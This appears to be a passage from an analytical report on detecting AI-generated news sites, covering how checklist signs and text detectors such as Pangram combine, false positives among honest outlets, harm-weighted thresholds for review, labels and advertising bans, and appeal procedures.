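The odds that a site is generated start at 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19. For a site with no masthead and no contact details but none of the other three signs, the invented rates for all five signs raise the odds to 0.48, a probability of 32%. If a text detector with 98% recall then flags the site, the probability rises to 99.7%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 1%. But if half of generated sites escape the detector, an unflagged site still has a 20% chance of being generated. The absence of a flag is therefore much weaker evidence that a site isn't generated than it was in 2025, and the site signals matter more.

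Multiplying odds like this assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If small outlets without staff pages also tend to reprint machine-written text, the two methods will misjudge the same outlets, and the combined probability will be too high.

### What NewsGuard's analysts add

NewsGuard analysts review every site that Pangram's software flags, because a text detector can't show whether a site discloses its use of AI or would mislead an average reader.

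This is a big change from NewsGuard's first count in 2023, when the text of articles often showed that AI had written them. Poynter, an American journalism institute, reports that dozens of articles on BestBudgetUSA.com contained chatbot phrases, such as an apology for being unable to write 1,500 words. NewsGuard's reporters also wrote to several of the sites' owners, who tried to play down or justify their use of AI.

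NewsGuard's announcement doesn't include how many flagged sites the analysts reject, so the precision of the first step, which largely determines their workload, is unknown. If each review takes half an hour and NewsGuard adds 500 sites a month, analysts would need about 255 hours a month at 98% precision, which is less than two full-time jobs. At the checklist's 22% precision, they would need more than 1,100 hours, or about seven jobs.

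Reviewers can also become too trusting. An analyst who knows that Pangram flagged every site in the queue has reason to expect each one to be generated. Mixing in some unflagged sites without identifying them would show how often analysts wrongly confirm a site.

### Honest outlets that get flagged

Volunteer-run town papers are the checklist's most obvious false positives, since a Gmail address and a missing staff page can be enough to meet the two-sign rule. A text detector should clear the volunteers' own articles, but many small outlets also reprint press releases. Aerts (2026), in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, reports that 48% of the releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor, contained AI-generated text in June, about double the share a year earlier. If an outlet prints three releases for every article of its own, a sample of 15 pages could easily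 make the site look AI-generated. The sample should therefore leave out press releases and agency copy, which a program can often find by searching for the same text elsewhere.

Some outlets withhold staff names for safety. Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently, a group of Syrian citizen journalists, kept most of its members anonymous while the Islamic State controlled Raqqa, and the Islamic State murdered several people connected with it. A detector that treats missing names as suspicious would penalise the group for a sensible precaution. Evidence from the text is much fairer to these outlets. A reviewer can also accept names in confidence or ask a press freedom organisation that knows the group to vouch for it.

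Newspapers that use AI are a harder problem, because the text detector may be correct when it flags their articles as AI-generated. In the 2025 study of American newspapers by Russell and colleagues, Pangram classified 1.7% of articles as partly or fully AI-generated at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The share was 31.0% for articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, and above 15% for two groups of local newspapers.

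Whether such newspapers get flagged depends on how the results for individual articles are combined. Suppose Pangram would flag 15% of a newspaper's articles and a program samples 15 at random. There is a 91% chance that Pangram flags at least one of them, so a rule that flags a newspaper for a single AI article would catch nearly every such newspaper. The chance that Pangram flags eight or more is about 0.06%, so a rule that requires a majority would almost never catch one. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 35% of the pages in its July 2026 sample that had a publication date after ChatGPT's launch, which makes a rule based on single pages even less useful.

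The sample also has to cover the whole newspaper. Pangram flagged 81% of weather articles at Advance Publications, a large newspaper owner that discloses its use of AI for weather reports. A program that sampled only 15 weather reports would almost certainly misclassify a real newspaper as AI-generated.

A few honest newspapers may publish mostly AI drafts that editors have checked. Suppose 1% of the 9,500 honest outlets in the example above do. The detector would flag about 93 of them and 11 other honest outlets, and its precision would fall from 98% to 82%. He and Govindan's 0.12% can't reflect this, because no site in 2014 used a chatbot. Disclosure doesn't help much, since few newspapers mention their use of AI, and 186 of the 200 that Russell and colleagues checked by hand had no public policy on it. Sadeghi and colleagues exclude sites that have effective human oversight, but an analyst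 may have to ask the editor whether a site has it.

Template text, a kind of automation older than chatbots, also causes false alarms. In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined more than 40,000 news articles and counted one as AI-generated only if at least two of three detectors agreed. Some of the flagged articles from radio stations and other broadcasters were template text, such as weather forecasts and subscription advertisements. Requiring two detectors to agree removes errors that only one makes, but not errors they share.

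People who write English as a second language may also be at greater risk of being wrongly flagged. Pangram reported that its May 2026 version produced fewer false positives on their writing than earlier versions. Any test of a detector should therefore include local news sites for immigrant communities.

### Choosing a threshold for each action

A detector's default threshold reflects its maker's priorities. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, compares two ways to set a threshold. One is to choose the threshold with the largest gap between recall and false positive rate, and the other is to let the user decide how many errors of each kind are tolerable. The first method treats a false accusation and a missed site as equally important, which is rarely true.

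A simple calculation shows how to choose. Let F be the harm from acting against an honest outlet and M the harm from leaving a generated site alone. If p is the probability that a site is generated, acting causes an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing causes p × M. Acting is better when

p > F / (F + M)

Here are three possible actions, with invented values for the harms.

| Action | F compared with M | Minimum probability | Evidence that could be enough |
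|---|---|---|---|
| Put the site in a queue for review | 1 to 4 | 20% | Two checklist signs, or a shared account with a confirmed generated site |
| Show readers a warning label | 9 to 1 | 90% | A majority of 15 varied articles flagged, confirmed by an analyst |
| Stop its advertising income | 49 to 1 | 98% | The same, plus outside evidence such as a false owner, and time for the outlet to reply |

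The checklist's 22% precision is just enough for the review queue but far too low for a warning label, which would be wrong nearly four times out of five. That figure is also an average, and a site with four signs is much more likely to be AI-generated than one with two.

The wording of a label affects how much harm a mistake does. An outlet can dispute the claim that "most of the 15 articles we checked in November appear to be AI-generated". Calling it a "fake news site" accuses it of lying, which a text detector can't show. Readers are already arguing about such labels. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) quotes one critic's summary, "guilty until proven human", of the newsletter company Substack's decision to let readers scan posts with Pangram.

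Losing advertising is the most serious of the three because it can close a small outlet, and the outlet may not know why its income fell. NewsGuard supplies its list to advertising platforms such as The Trade Desk, where buyers can exclude the listed sites before bidding for ad space. Whoever maintains such a list should tell each outlet before adding it, or at the same time if advance warning would let an operator move the money elsewhere.

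### Handling appeals

The notice should name the articles the detector examined, the date, and any checklist signs that counted against the site. The reviewer should keep the saved copies of those pages. A different person should decide the appeal, and if the site has a long local history, it makes sense to suspend the penalty during the appeal.

Reporters' notes and an email prove little, because an operator can generate them as easily as a staff page. Confirmation from someone outside the outlet is stronger evidence, for example from a town clerk who sees its reporter at council meetings or a person quoted in a story who remembers the interview. A small honest outlet could name several such people in an afternoon, while the operator of a site that publishes 300 articles a day would struggle to name one.

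When an appeal succeeds, the reviewer should also reconsider any site that was listed because it shared an account with the cleared one. If the mistake came from weather reports or press releases, the reviewer should also recheck other outlets with the same content.

Rechecking a random sample of listed sites is a better way to measure how often the system is wrong than counting successful appeals. Some outlets never learn that they are on the list, and others lack the time to object. If reviewers recheck 200 sites and find four mistakes, the error rate is about 2%, and plausibly between 0.5% and 5%.

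Listings should expire as well. Harrison Dupré and Christian reported that Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing. If it sold one of its titles to a publisher who hired reporters, an old listing would cut off a real newsroom's advertising income. Checking a new set of 15 articles published after the sale would cost about a dollar.
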